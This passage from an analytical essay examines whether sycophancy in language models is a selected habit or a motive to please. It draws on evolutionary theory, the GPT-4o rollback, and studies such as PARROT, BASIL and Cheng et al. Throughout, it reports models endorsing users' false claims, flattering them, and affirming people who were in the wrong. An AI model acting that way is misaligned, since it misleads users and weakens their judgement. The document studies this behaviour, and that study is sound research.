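In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) sets out the test on which Sober's argument depends. If an organism has trait G because selection favoured G over trait B, the test is whether that same organism would have had B if selection had favoured B instead. Sober thinks it would not, because its parent would either have left no offspring or have had offspring with the same traits as before. Likewise, if the ruler had dismissed those who believed in his plan, the sincere adviser would have lost her post but would still have believed in the plan.

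The argument assumes that an organism could not have had different parents. Birch grants this but rejects the test. Suppose a traveller is stuck in London because there are leaves on the line there and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Without the strike, the leaves would still have kept him in London, so the test implies that the strike doesn't help to explain why he is in London rather than Paris. Similarly, suppose a moth is dark because its parents carried a gene for dark colouring, and pale parents would have died before they could breed. If its parents had been pale, this moth would not have existed, so the test absurdly implies that its parents' genes don't help to explain its colour.

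A single edited model passes even Sober's test, because the same model would have come to correct users more often if raters had rewarded corrections. Training therefore explains why this particular model agrees with users, as Neander's view would suggest. Sober could accept this explanation too, since training resembles upbringing more than ancestry in this respect, and nobody denies that what happens to an individual during its life can explain its traits.

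Each edit in training starts from the weights that earlier edits left, so training would be cumulative in the way Neander describes even if each saved version of a model counted as a new individual descended from the one before. Repeated rounds can therefore turn a very rare kind of answer into the usual one.

### Agreement where nobody rewarded it

Suppose a model's tendency to agree depends on a single adjustable number, θ. It agrees with users' opinions of their own poems with probability σ(θ), and with their mistaken beliefs about medicines with probability σ(θ − 2), where

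σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

If θ starts at 0, the model agrees about poems 50 per cent of the time and about medicines 12 per cent. Raters see only the conversations about poems, and their rewards raise θ to 1. The model now agrees about poems 73 per cent of the time and about medicines 27 per cent. Its rate of agreement about medicines has more than doubled, although nobody rated those answers.

If the two kinds of conversation had separate numbers, the second rate would have stayed at 12 per cent. A market is more like this, since the closure of some bakeries doesn't change how foundries set their prices. Dismissing advisers who disliked the ruler's poems could also leave fewer advisers who doubted his medicines, but only if the same people held both opinions.

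*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) gives a more general rule for models with a simple final layer. Training on one context affects another in proportion to

*K* = 1 + *x* · *x′*

where *x* and *x′* are the lists of numbers by which the network represents the two contexts. The product *x* · *x′* is large when the representations are alike. When they have nothing in common it is zero, but *K* is still 1, so some of the effect carries over. It disappears only if the product is −1, and it reverses if the product is lower still.

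Large networks have many weights and can learn to treat poems and medicines differently, especially if raters penalise agreement about medicines. But shared weights limit Alchian's kind of forecast. An observer who knows what raters reward can expect more agreement on the subjects where they reward it, but can't tell how far it will spread without knowing how the network represents other subjects. The spread is not evidence of a motive either, because the toy model becomes more agreeable about medicines although it contains only one number and nothing that represents anyone's approval.

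### When training follows the replicator equation

The replicator equation, in which an answer spreads at a rate set by how far its score exceeds the average, describes some kinds of reinforcement learning better than others. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare it with the policy gradient, a basic method that adjusts a model in whatever direction most increases its expected reward. A model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If an option has probability π and reward *r*, and the average reward is *r̄*, the two rules change its logit at these rates:

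replicator equation: *r* − *r̄*

policy gradient: π × (*r* − *r̄*)

The extra π slows learning about rare answers, because a model learns from the answers it writes. Suppose that agreeing with the user scores 1 and correcting them scores 0. At the same learning rate, the policy gradient takes about twice as long as the replicator equation to raise agreement from 30 to 50 per cent, and about twelve times as long to raise it from 1 to 50 per cent.

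Hennes and colleagues removed the factor with a one-line change to the algorithm. The modified method matches the discrete-time replicator equation exactly if there is only one situation, each option has its own logit, and every update uses the rewards of all the options. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the method learns from sampled actions instead, its updates are noisier than those of the unmodified algorithm.

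Training with the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, also matches the replicator equation exactly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this result and calls the ordinary gradient a "warped" version of the equation. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) likewise treats the equation as a simplification of standard training.

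The warping can affect which kind of flattery a model ends up with. Suppose a model agrees bluntly ("You're right") in 40 per cent of its answers, agrees with reasons in 20 per cent and corrects the user in the rest, and that both kinds of agreement earn the same high score. Under the replicator equation, blunt agreement stays twice as common as reasoned agreement. Under the policy gradient, the ratio grows, because each update raises the probability of the more common answer proportionally more. The model could end up agreeing bluntly even though raters liked reasoned agreement just as much.

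The policy gradient can also be slow to respond when rewards change. Hennes and colleagues simulated a player who tries to match an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent chose heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails after that. By then, the player trained with the policy gradient was so unlikely to choose tails that it adapted slowly. Similarly, a model that has almost stopped correcting people may take a long time to start again after raters come to prefer being corrected.

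RLHF's penalty for departing from the base policy reduces both problems. It keeps rare answers from disappearing. If training on a single prompt continues until the policy stops changing, the model also reaches the same ideal policy by either route. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* describes models with separate parameters that overshoot under such a penalty and then return. The route matters more when developers stop training early or use a weak penalty.

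### Flatterers in the starting text

Alchian removed motives from his model to see what survival could explain without them. Developers can't remove motives from pretraining text. It includes dedications to patrons, sales letters, job applications and novels about courtiers, and many of their writers wanted to win someone's favour. So when training on approval begins, the behaviours it selects among already include techniques that people invented to please.

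A clerk who copies compliments from a book of sample letters may want nothing from the recipient. The compliments still work because earlier writers thought carefully about what patrons liked to hear. Similarly, Alchian's firms copy a conventional mark-up without knowing why it succeeded elsewhere.

Even if nothing in training aims at flattery, motives help explain why the model flatters so well. This doesn't show that the model has acquired those motives, just as a clerk can copy letters asking for a pension without coming to want one.

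### Selection among finished versions

Alchian's argument fits more closely when a company chooses between finished versions of a model. The versions differ, the company releases some and discards others, and later versions build on those it released. Users then choose between products. Sober's view holds for any one of these choices, because a company's decision explains why the public got a flattering version, but not why that version flattered. If the company builds the next version from that one, selection becomes cumulative.

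Eicher (2026) simulated such a process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one value for how well it does on a test and another for the good or harm it does in the world. Models that score well leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm, so the word implies no intention to deceive.

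When test results were unrelated to real value, a quarter of the possible beliefs were deceptive, but 35 per cent of those the models held at the end were. When test results matched real value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. In another simulation, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups: good ones, nearly neutral ones and harmful ones that scored as well as the good. Only a tenth of beliefs were drawn from the harmful group, but 32 per cent of those in the final population were deceptive. Stronger selection mostly made the simpler simulation settle sooner and didn't much change the outcome.

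The simulation assumes that some harmful traits do well on the test. Whether flattery is one of them depends on what companies measure before a release and what users do afterwards.

### The GPT-4o update

By the time of the April 2025 update, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. Its developers test many small changes to training separately and then combine them. OpenAI suspects that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data caused the sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Developers can go wrong by combining changes they tested one at a time, as Alchian's grasshopper can by climbing one step at a time.

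OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the expert testers' impressions.

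The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

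This episode involved two kinds of selection. Users' clicks helped change the weights during training, and the A/B test then helped determine whether the finished version would be released to the public. Both measured mainly what users liked at the time, so the test was poorly suited to catching a fault that the clicks had encouraged.

The warnings sound stronger in a New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, than in OpenAI's account. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but others overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), The Star's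 republication of the investigation, describes emails that the company's leaders received in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, which in a market would look like a sign of a good product.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "clearly has different goals than they want for it". He was comparing its behaviour with OpenAI's written rules, and such a mismatch shows that the model only behaved as if it had goals.

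GPT-4o outlasted the update. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but brought it back after some paying subscribers complained that they needed more time to move their work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. One wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

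According to OpenAI, the earlier complaints "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and more ways to customise them. A trait can therefore continue in later models after the original product is gone, much as successful practices spread between firms in Alchian's account. But the subscribers asked for warmth, and a warm model can still tell people they are wrong.

### How often models affirm users, and how users respond

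Myra Cheng and colleagues published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in the journal *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, using three sets of material:

| Material | Number of items | How often people endorsed the action | How often models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
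| Reddit posts whose writers readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by design | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | No figure | 47% |

Their main result is that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since their chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. If so, models endorsed the action in about 87 per cent of the requests for advice.

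Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, up to 62 and 28 per cent.

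Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to the model with similar questions. If people really were 13 per cent more likely to return each week, a sycophantic product would keep 3.4 times as many of its original users after ten weeks as a critical product that started with the same number. But Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate their likelihood of returning on a seven-point scale, and didn't observe whether they came back.

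The word "preferred" also needs care, because separate groups rated the two kinds of model and nobody chose between them. The critical version disapproved of what the participant had done, and there was no neutral version, so the ratings show only that people responded better to approval than to disapproval. A product that asked sensible questions before taking sides might do as well as either.

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they liked the models for that reason, users may reward flattery only while they mistake it for an honest opinion, and a market would then favour subtle flattery over obvious flattery. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes the psychologist Anat Perry, who was not involved in the study, as saying that people aren't really aware of the danger.

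### Choosing with the results in view

Charles Darwin distinguished breeders who set out to change a breed from those who changed it unintentionally by keeping their best animals. He called the second practice unconscious selection. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 resembles it, because the company wanted a version that people liked and its tests couldn't show that people liked it partly for its flattery.

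The comparison weakened once OpenAI published its explanation. Since May 2025 developers have had a clear public warning that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and Cheng and colleagues later added figures. A company that still chooses versions by return rates without checking for sycophancy can foresee the result, even if it doesn't want it.

A company can foresee flattery without aiming at it. Suppose it finds a second version of its model that brings users back just as often without flattering them. If it switches, it wanted the return visits and had tolerated the flattery. If it keeps the first version for the sake of the flattery, it is selecting with intent. Companies seldom face such a clear choice, but their tests are some evidence of their aims. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its checks and to let personality problems block a release. A developer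 that does this is deliberately selecting against flattery.

This doesn't affect Alchian's forecast, which allows for owners who know exactly what they are doing, but it matters for Elster's stricter kind of explanation. That explanation requires that the people who benefit from a practice not recognise where the benefit comes from, and developers who have read the studies do recognise it.

The market evidence on whether flattery increases usage is mixed. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill wrote that making ChatGPT safer had led to "less usage", in a passage quoted in the essay *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*. However, by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Fortune put this at about 100,000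 people.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so most users couldn't have chosen it. The people who moved to newer models may also have found that those models kept enough of GPT-4o's warmth. Each new model also differs from the last in many ways, so it is hard to attribute its success or failure to any one trait.

The rollback is better evidence that flattery can repel people. The A/B test had suggested that users liked the new version, but within three days of the full release OpenAI decided to withdraw it, partly because of their feedback. Flattery may please someone in a single conversation but become tiresome, or easier to notice, when everyone is receiving it and comparing examples.

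A product should also lose more users by flattering them if they find out that it was wrong. A programmer who is told that faulty code is excellent will discover the mistake when the code fails to run, and may try a competitor. Someone who is told that a quarrel was entirely her sister's fault may never learn otherwise, and so has no reason to leave.

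## Evidence that separates a selected habit from a motive to please

Training and markets can favour flattery whether it comes from a habit or a motive, so we can't tell from raters' choices or sales figures which one a model has. To find out, researchers have to change something that would make a difference to a model with a motive to please but not to one with only a habit. At a royal court, for example, an observer could replace the ruler with his heir or forbid compliments, then watch what each adviser did. Five changes of this kind would help distinguish a habit from a motive in a language model.

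| What changes | If the model has a motive to please | If it has only a habit of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The user says something the model could recognise as false | It works out the right answer but withholds it when agreement will please | The user's claim shapes the answer directly, whatever the model could have worked out |
| Some listeners can reward the model and others can't | It flatters those who can | It responds to the same wording from anyone |
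| Nobody can approve or disapprove | It stops flattering | It goes on flattering |
| The usual flattery stops winning approval | It finds other ways to please, including some that nobody has rewarded | It carries on for a while or stops, and nothing takes its place |
| Researchers strengthen or weaken one kind of flattery inside the model | Other kinds change too, because they serve the same aim | Other kinds stay much as they were |

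Some of these predictions depend on what the model wants. A chatbot that seeks high scores has a reason to favour people who influence its scores, but one that wants people to be pleased would also flatter people who don't. A habit can also look like a motive if it is triggered by something that tends to accompany approval. For example, a chatbot may have learned to praise a poem more warmly when the user says "I wrote this", without expecting to gain anything. A single result can therefore be evidence for or against a motive, but it can't settle whether the chatbot has one.

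### Knowing better while agreeing

Researchers usually test for knowledge by asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer attached. In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) did this with 22 models and 1,302 multiple-choice questions. In the medical questions, for example, the user claimed to be an experienced physician and confidently recommended a wrong option. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 72 per cent of all the questions correctly when asked neutrally, but only 18 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer. It switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 54 per cent of the questions.

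Newer and larger models adopted the user's wrong answer much less often. GPT-5 did so 4 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at most 11 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the very small Qwen 2.5-1.5B. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate fell to 69 per cent for the version with 7 billion weights and 36 per cent for the one with 14 billion. Researchers who look inside models need access to the weights and often choose open models with fewer than 10 billion, so their findings may not apply to the leading chatbots.

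Knowing better does not by itself show a motive. When a waiter says "Enjoy your meal", a customer may reply "You too" out of habit, even though he knows the waiter isn't about to eat. Similarly, a right answer to a neutral question shows that a model can produce that answer, but not that it produced and then suppressed it when the user disagreed. A motive also doesn't require knowing better, since a careerist would call the ruler's plan sound even if he thought it was.

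Models never trained on approval can also agree with a user's wrong answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of about 7 billion weights a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and added a sentence in which the user stated a belief in one of the three wrong options. The models chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and every model chose it at least 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Two of the seven, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, are base models, which are trained only to predict text. Training on approval can't have given them a motive to agree, but a text predictor may well repeat an answer that has just appeared in its prompt.

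A motive would be more plausible if the model first arrived at the right answer and then set it aside because of how the user would react. Wang and colleagues looked for the first step in Llama 3.1 8B. A model processes text in a series of layers, and a method called the logit lens estimates which answer it would give if it stopped after each one. In the early layers, Llama favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. Without the user's opinion, it began to favour the right answer at around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion, it moved towards the user's answer at about the same point and never strongly favoured the right one.

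The late layers also helped to cause the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity in one late layer with activity from the neutral version of the question, the model agreed with wrong opinions much less often. When they did the reverse, a model given no opinion chose the wrong option 47 per cent of the time. On this evidence, the user's opinion prevents the right answer from emerging, which is more like a habit than like withholding a known answer to please the user.

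Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, reached a similar conclusion about three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. They used questions from medical licensing exams and added a hint that a person with some level of medical training favoured a wrong option. Using questions without hints, they trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read the right answer from the model's internal activity. On questions where Gemma-2-9B gave in to a physician's hint, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent in the late layers, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erased the right answer.

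"Erased" may be too strong, because a probe that detects the model's preferred option will detect a different one once the preference changes, and the knowledge may survive elsewhere in the model. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma was asked to predict the test results of a diabetic patient who had stopped taking insulin. It correctly wrote that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high. The model still had the relevant knowledge but did not use it to choose.

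Other evidence suggests that models can register a falsehood while agreeing with it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it repeated a user's true claim and when it repeated a false one, such as 18 − 12 = 5, using questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement looked almost identical. By the middle layers, a simple measurement could distinguish them nearly perfectly.

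This result seems to conflict with the findings on Llama and Gemma, but the tasks were different. The answer to a small sum may be easier for a model to retain than the answer to a medical exam question. Vennemeyer and colleagues also took their measurements at the end of a sentence, so the activity they measured may partly reflect a mistake the model had already made. More importantly, all these methods measure whether the model represents the right answer. A motive also requires a state that represents how the user will react and helps to select the reply, and none of these experiments tested for such a state.

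### Separating sycophancy from reasonable updating

*BASIL* separates sycophancy from a reasonable response to evidence by asking a model for the same probability in three ways. The model first estimates how likely an outcome is without being told anyone's opinion. It estimates again after reading that someone with an ordinary first name believes the outcome will happen, and a third time after reading that the user believes it. The shift between the first two estimates measures the influence of another person's opinion. Any further shift in the third estimate comes from the opinion being the user's own.

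The questions, which had no certain answer, asked how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether people in a given country would find some behaviour acceptable. BASIL measures shifts in log-odds, so a move from 1 to 2 per cent counts for more than one from 50 to 51. For Llama 3.2 1B, the user-specific shift was 1.163, enough to move an estimate from 50 to 76 per cent, while the other person's opinion had almost no effect. For GPT-4o mini, the other person's opinion produced a shift of 0.323, enough to move an estimate from 50 to 58 per cent, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.075, or about 2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a small user-specific shift, of 0.069.

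Most of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred when the opinion belonged to somebody else, but a simple before-and-after test would have counted most of the shift as sycophancy. Either a motive to please the user or a habit of responding to the words "I believe" would produce the small remaining shift. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect of grammar in the seven models they tested, which agreed with wrong opinions 13.6 per cent more on average when an expert spoke in the first person than when the prompt described the expert as "they".

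BASIL also checks whether a model's estimates fit together. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40 per cent chance of ending in a deal. It also estimates that sellers make an early concession in 60 per cent of negotiations that succeed and 20 per cent of those that fail. If the seller makes such a concession, Bayes' rule gives

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67

If a model raises its estimate from 75 to 85 per cent when the user predicts a deal, it moves further from its own figures. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent would bring it closer to them, but only by accident. BASIL found that a user's opinion generally increased the error of estimates that were already too high and reduced the error of those that were too low. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out sycophancy.

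### Recognising that someone is there

A careerist pays more attention to powerful people, while a simpler habit might respond to anyone who speaks. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) investigated how sycophancy depends on whether a model recognises that it is addressing somebody. They call this quality of language addressivity, a term from the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin.

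One study compared base and post-trained versions of two models from 2024, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training is the later part of training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Three kinds of cue can indicate that a model's output has an addressee. The chat format marks one part of the text as the user's turn, the prompt may include an instruction to reply rather than continue the text, and the user may write "I think" rather than "my friend thinks".

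Sun and colleagues ran the models on matched texts with and without each cue. For each cue, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the feature whose activity differed most. Removing these features usually made the models worse at working out who was speaking to whom in a group conversation. Before the removal, base models did about as well as post-trained ones, so the ability to recognise an addressee seems to come from pretraining.

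Next, they added the features to the models' activity during several tests of sycophancy, which measured whether a model abandoned a right answer when challenged, how readily it validated people who asked for advice, and how soon it changed sides in a debate. In the post-trained Gemma, strengthening the feature associated with being asked for a reply raised the rate of abandoned answers from 75 to 85 per cent. It also raised the score for validating people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong from 0.50 to 0.81. Strengthening the opposite feature lowered that score to 0.41.

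Steering shifted sycophancy significantly in the intended direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the post-trained Gemma and 54 of 60 for the post-trained Llama, but in only 0 of 32 for the base Gemma and 4 of 32 for the base Llama. The base models had fewer comparisons because they can't hold a debate and have no chat format of their own. The count for Llama is slightly inflated because two of its six steering settings used the same feature and gave identical scores. Randomly chosen features had no such effect.

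In a separate comparison, Sun and colleagues took a feature from each base model and strengthened it in both the base and post-trained versions. This made post-trained Gemma 36 percentage points more likely to endorse a user's wrong answer, compared with less than 3 points for base Gemma. In Llama, it had almost no effect on how often either version endorsed wrong answers, but it made the post-trained model 37 points more likely to excuse people who were in the wrong, compared with 20 points for the base model.

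Post-training therefore seems to connect an existing ability to recognise a listener with a tendency to give way to one. This connection fits both a habit triggered by the presence of a listener and a motive to please, because pleasing a listener requires recognising that there is one.

### A model that had only ever talked to John

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the tendency depended on whom the models were addressing. They trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B as chatbots, but replaced the label "user" with "John" throughout. The models first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After training, the researchers replaced "John" with five names from different cultural backgrounds.

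The models were about as sycophantic towards the new names as towards John. The 9B model abandoned right answers 55 per cent of the time with John and 54 per cent on average with the others. For the smaller model, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. In its later layers, the smaller model paid less attention to the label "John" than to the unfamiliar names, so it processed them differently, but this made no clear difference to its sycophancy.

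The experiment is evidence against a habit of pleasing only John, but weaker evidence against a motive to please, because it varied people's names and not their power over the model. A model that wanted to please whoever had power over it wouldn't conclude that only people called John could have that power, even if the only person who had held it so far was called John. A model that wanted approval from whoever it was talking to would also have treated the names alike. A better test would be to tell the model that one person's ratings affect its training and another's don't, while keeping the names, opinions and wording the same.

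The smaller base model abandoned right answers only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent after it learned to imitate example answers and 56 per cent after it learned from preferences. Sycophancy can therefore become common before any training on preferences, as Yang and colleagues found in other open models. This means the tendency didn't have to come from a reward for agreement, though the model could still have copied a motive to please from the people or chatbots that wrote the examples.

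### Expertise, status and the power to reward

Several experiments that varied who holds the wrong opinion have produced conflicting results. When Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, each model's rate of agreement changed by at most 4.4 percentage points. Joswin and colleagues found a strong effect when a wrong hint came from a third party. A first-year medical student's hint had little influence, but the same hint from a board-certified physician reduced accuracy to 15 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 34 per cent for Gemma-2-9B.

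Neither result is strong evidence for or against a motive to please. An expert is more likely to be right than a beginner, so even a model indifferent to approval has a reason to give an expert's opinion more weight. And a model that wanted approval might value a beginner's approval as highly as a professor's. To test for a motive, researchers need to vary a listener's ability to reward the model separately from the listener's knowledge.

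Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, come closer to this. They asked 14 open models, from a 1-billion-weight Llama to much larger models released in 2025 and 2026, about 42,000 factual questions, with the user's opinion worded in 21 ways. In one version the user added, "I will be evaluating your response," and in another the user said they always trusted the expertise of AI. Accuracy differed by at most 0.02 between these two versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made little difference whether the user asked the model not to let them down or said that it didn't have to be accurate.

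A careerist model should have cared about the evaluation, so these results count modestly against such a motive. They don't rule it out, because a user who promises to evaluate an answer may plan to check whether it is correct. A model seeking approval would then have reasons both to agree with the user and to be correct, and these might cancel out. The sentence about evaluation may also have given the models little new information, since most chatbots were routinely scored during training.

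In the same experiment, the wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the greatest effect. When X was wrong, this wording reduced average accuracy from 0.57 to 0.28. Because the user has just said what "we" think, a model that answers X may simply be answering the question as asked, though its answer could also be read as a wish to belong to the user's group. Seo and colleagues warn that the wording may change the task.

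Models also defer to sources that can't reward them. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested five open models and three commercial ones, GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, by attributing the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of the eight models, the source's endorsement overturned 45 to 88 per cent of answers that had been right. Most models followed the source more than the user. OLMo-2 responded similarly to both, and neither attribution increased Gemini's errors.

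A source cannot give approval, so this deference looks more like a response to signs of authority than an attempt to win favour. But the user supplied the note and may have wanted the model to follow it. Trusting a verified source is also usually sensible, so this is a weaker test of flattery than one where the user only states an opinion.

Kumar and Chopra also examined the internals of the open models and found that deference to sources is partly separable from deference to users. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the internal direction associated with a source's endorsement reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the direction associated with a user's endorsement reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. The two directions were still very similar, and Kumar and Chopra suggest that they share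 a component that represents somebody having endorsed an answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, strengthening a direction learned from sources increased how often the model gave in to persistent users from 39 to 91 per cent. A general tendency to accept endorsed answers could explain this even if the model has no wish to please.

Status can also affect how models treat each other. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that status labels alone changed how often two equally capable models deferred to each other. The effect was modest, comparable to the difference between 50 and 65 per cent, and differences in ability mattered more. When the weaker model had the higher status, the effect of status disappeared and both models deferred about 75 per cent of the time. Someone seeking advancement would be expected to defer to a less capable superior, but these models were dealing with each other,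 not with people who could approve of them.

Some influences on sycophancy don't depend on the listener. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from before the question to after it, without changing the words, made all five models more sycophantic, by up to 9.9 percentage points. A motive to please doesn't explain the difference, because nobody's power or wishes had changed. The difference is easier to explain if models give more weight to text that comes later in the prompt.

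### When approval is unavailable

The most direct test would remove the possibility of approval. Researchers could tell a model that nobody will read or rate its answer and that a program will only record it, while keeping the user's opinion in the prompt. But the model would have to believe this, and if a motive to please works through habits, the flattery might take some time to change.

Existing experiments instead change the kind of conversation. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared three prompts on topics where the model tended to agree with whichever side the user took. The model agreed 93 per cent of the time when the prompt framed the conversation as a casual one between friends, 5 per cent with no such framing, and 2 per cent when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment.

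These results show that the model's agreement depends heavily on the setting, as we would expect if it had a motive to please. A friend may want support, whereas someone who asks for an honest assessment probably wants frankness. But a model that follows instructions, or imitates how friends talk, would behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could keep the friendly wording and tell the model that the friend will never see the reply. If agreement stayed near 93 per cent, the wording would be causing it.

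*Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes Kim and Khashabi's finding that models yielded to a user's objection more often when it came as conversational feedback than when the prompt presented the exchange as an evaluation task. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), adding "What do you think?" to a user's message increased excessive praise in every model tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude. Claude praised slightly less often overall, but more of its praise was excessive. The question may suggest that the user wants reassurance, or it may only be a cue for praise because compliments often follow it in human conversation.

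*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to agree more when they have any earlier context about the user. Mirroring of the user's outlook increases only when the context reveals that outlook. A model that wanted to please would use this information, but so would one that had learned to continue a conversation in keeping with what came before. The general rise in agreement is harder to explain as a calculated attempt to please, because it doesn't require information about what would please the user.

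### One aim or separate habits

An adviser who wants a promotion may both agree with the ruler and praise him. If a model had a single aim like this, researchers might expect its agreement and its praise to be connected. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether they could change these behaviours separately.

The researchers compared examples with and without each of three behaviours (praise, true agreement and false agreement) and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity. This difference gives a direction that they can add to the activity later to strengthen the behaviour, which is called steering. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to the directions for true and false agreement in every layer. In Qwen3-30B, steering false agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers and the other behaviours by at most 1.0. Steering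 praise changed it by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where praise changed by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

Agreement remained separable in harder tests, including conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. The evidence on praise is weaker. The researchers created their examples by adding compliments such as "You are fantastic" to answers about arithmetic and simple facts, and did not test flattery that arose naturally. When a chatbot calls a weak business plan visionary, its praise may be more closely connected with agreement.

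These results are evidence against a single mechanism for all sycophancy, but not against a single aim. A courtier uses different skills to agree and to pay compliments, so he could lose one and keep the other. His ambition would show in how he chose between them. To test for a similar aim in a model, researchers could suppress its agreement and see whether its praise increased to compensate. The main steering experiments couldn't show this because they strengthened false agreement and praise instead of suppressing them.

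Some evidence suggests that a common cause can produce several kinds of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides people's impressions of sycophancy into three facets, including excitement and obsequiousness. In every study, models instructed to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three. An instruction can therefore coordinate separate behaviours, much as a motive could. But a model can portray a flatterer without wanting anyone's favour, and the result doesn't show that models coordinate these behaviours without being told to.

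Earlier researchers had also raised or lowered "sycophancy" as a whole by steering models along one direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that if the examples used to find that direction mix agreement with praise, the average direction will partly overlap with both. The fact that such steering works is therefore not evidence that the model has a single aim.

### Does training remove the habit or move it?

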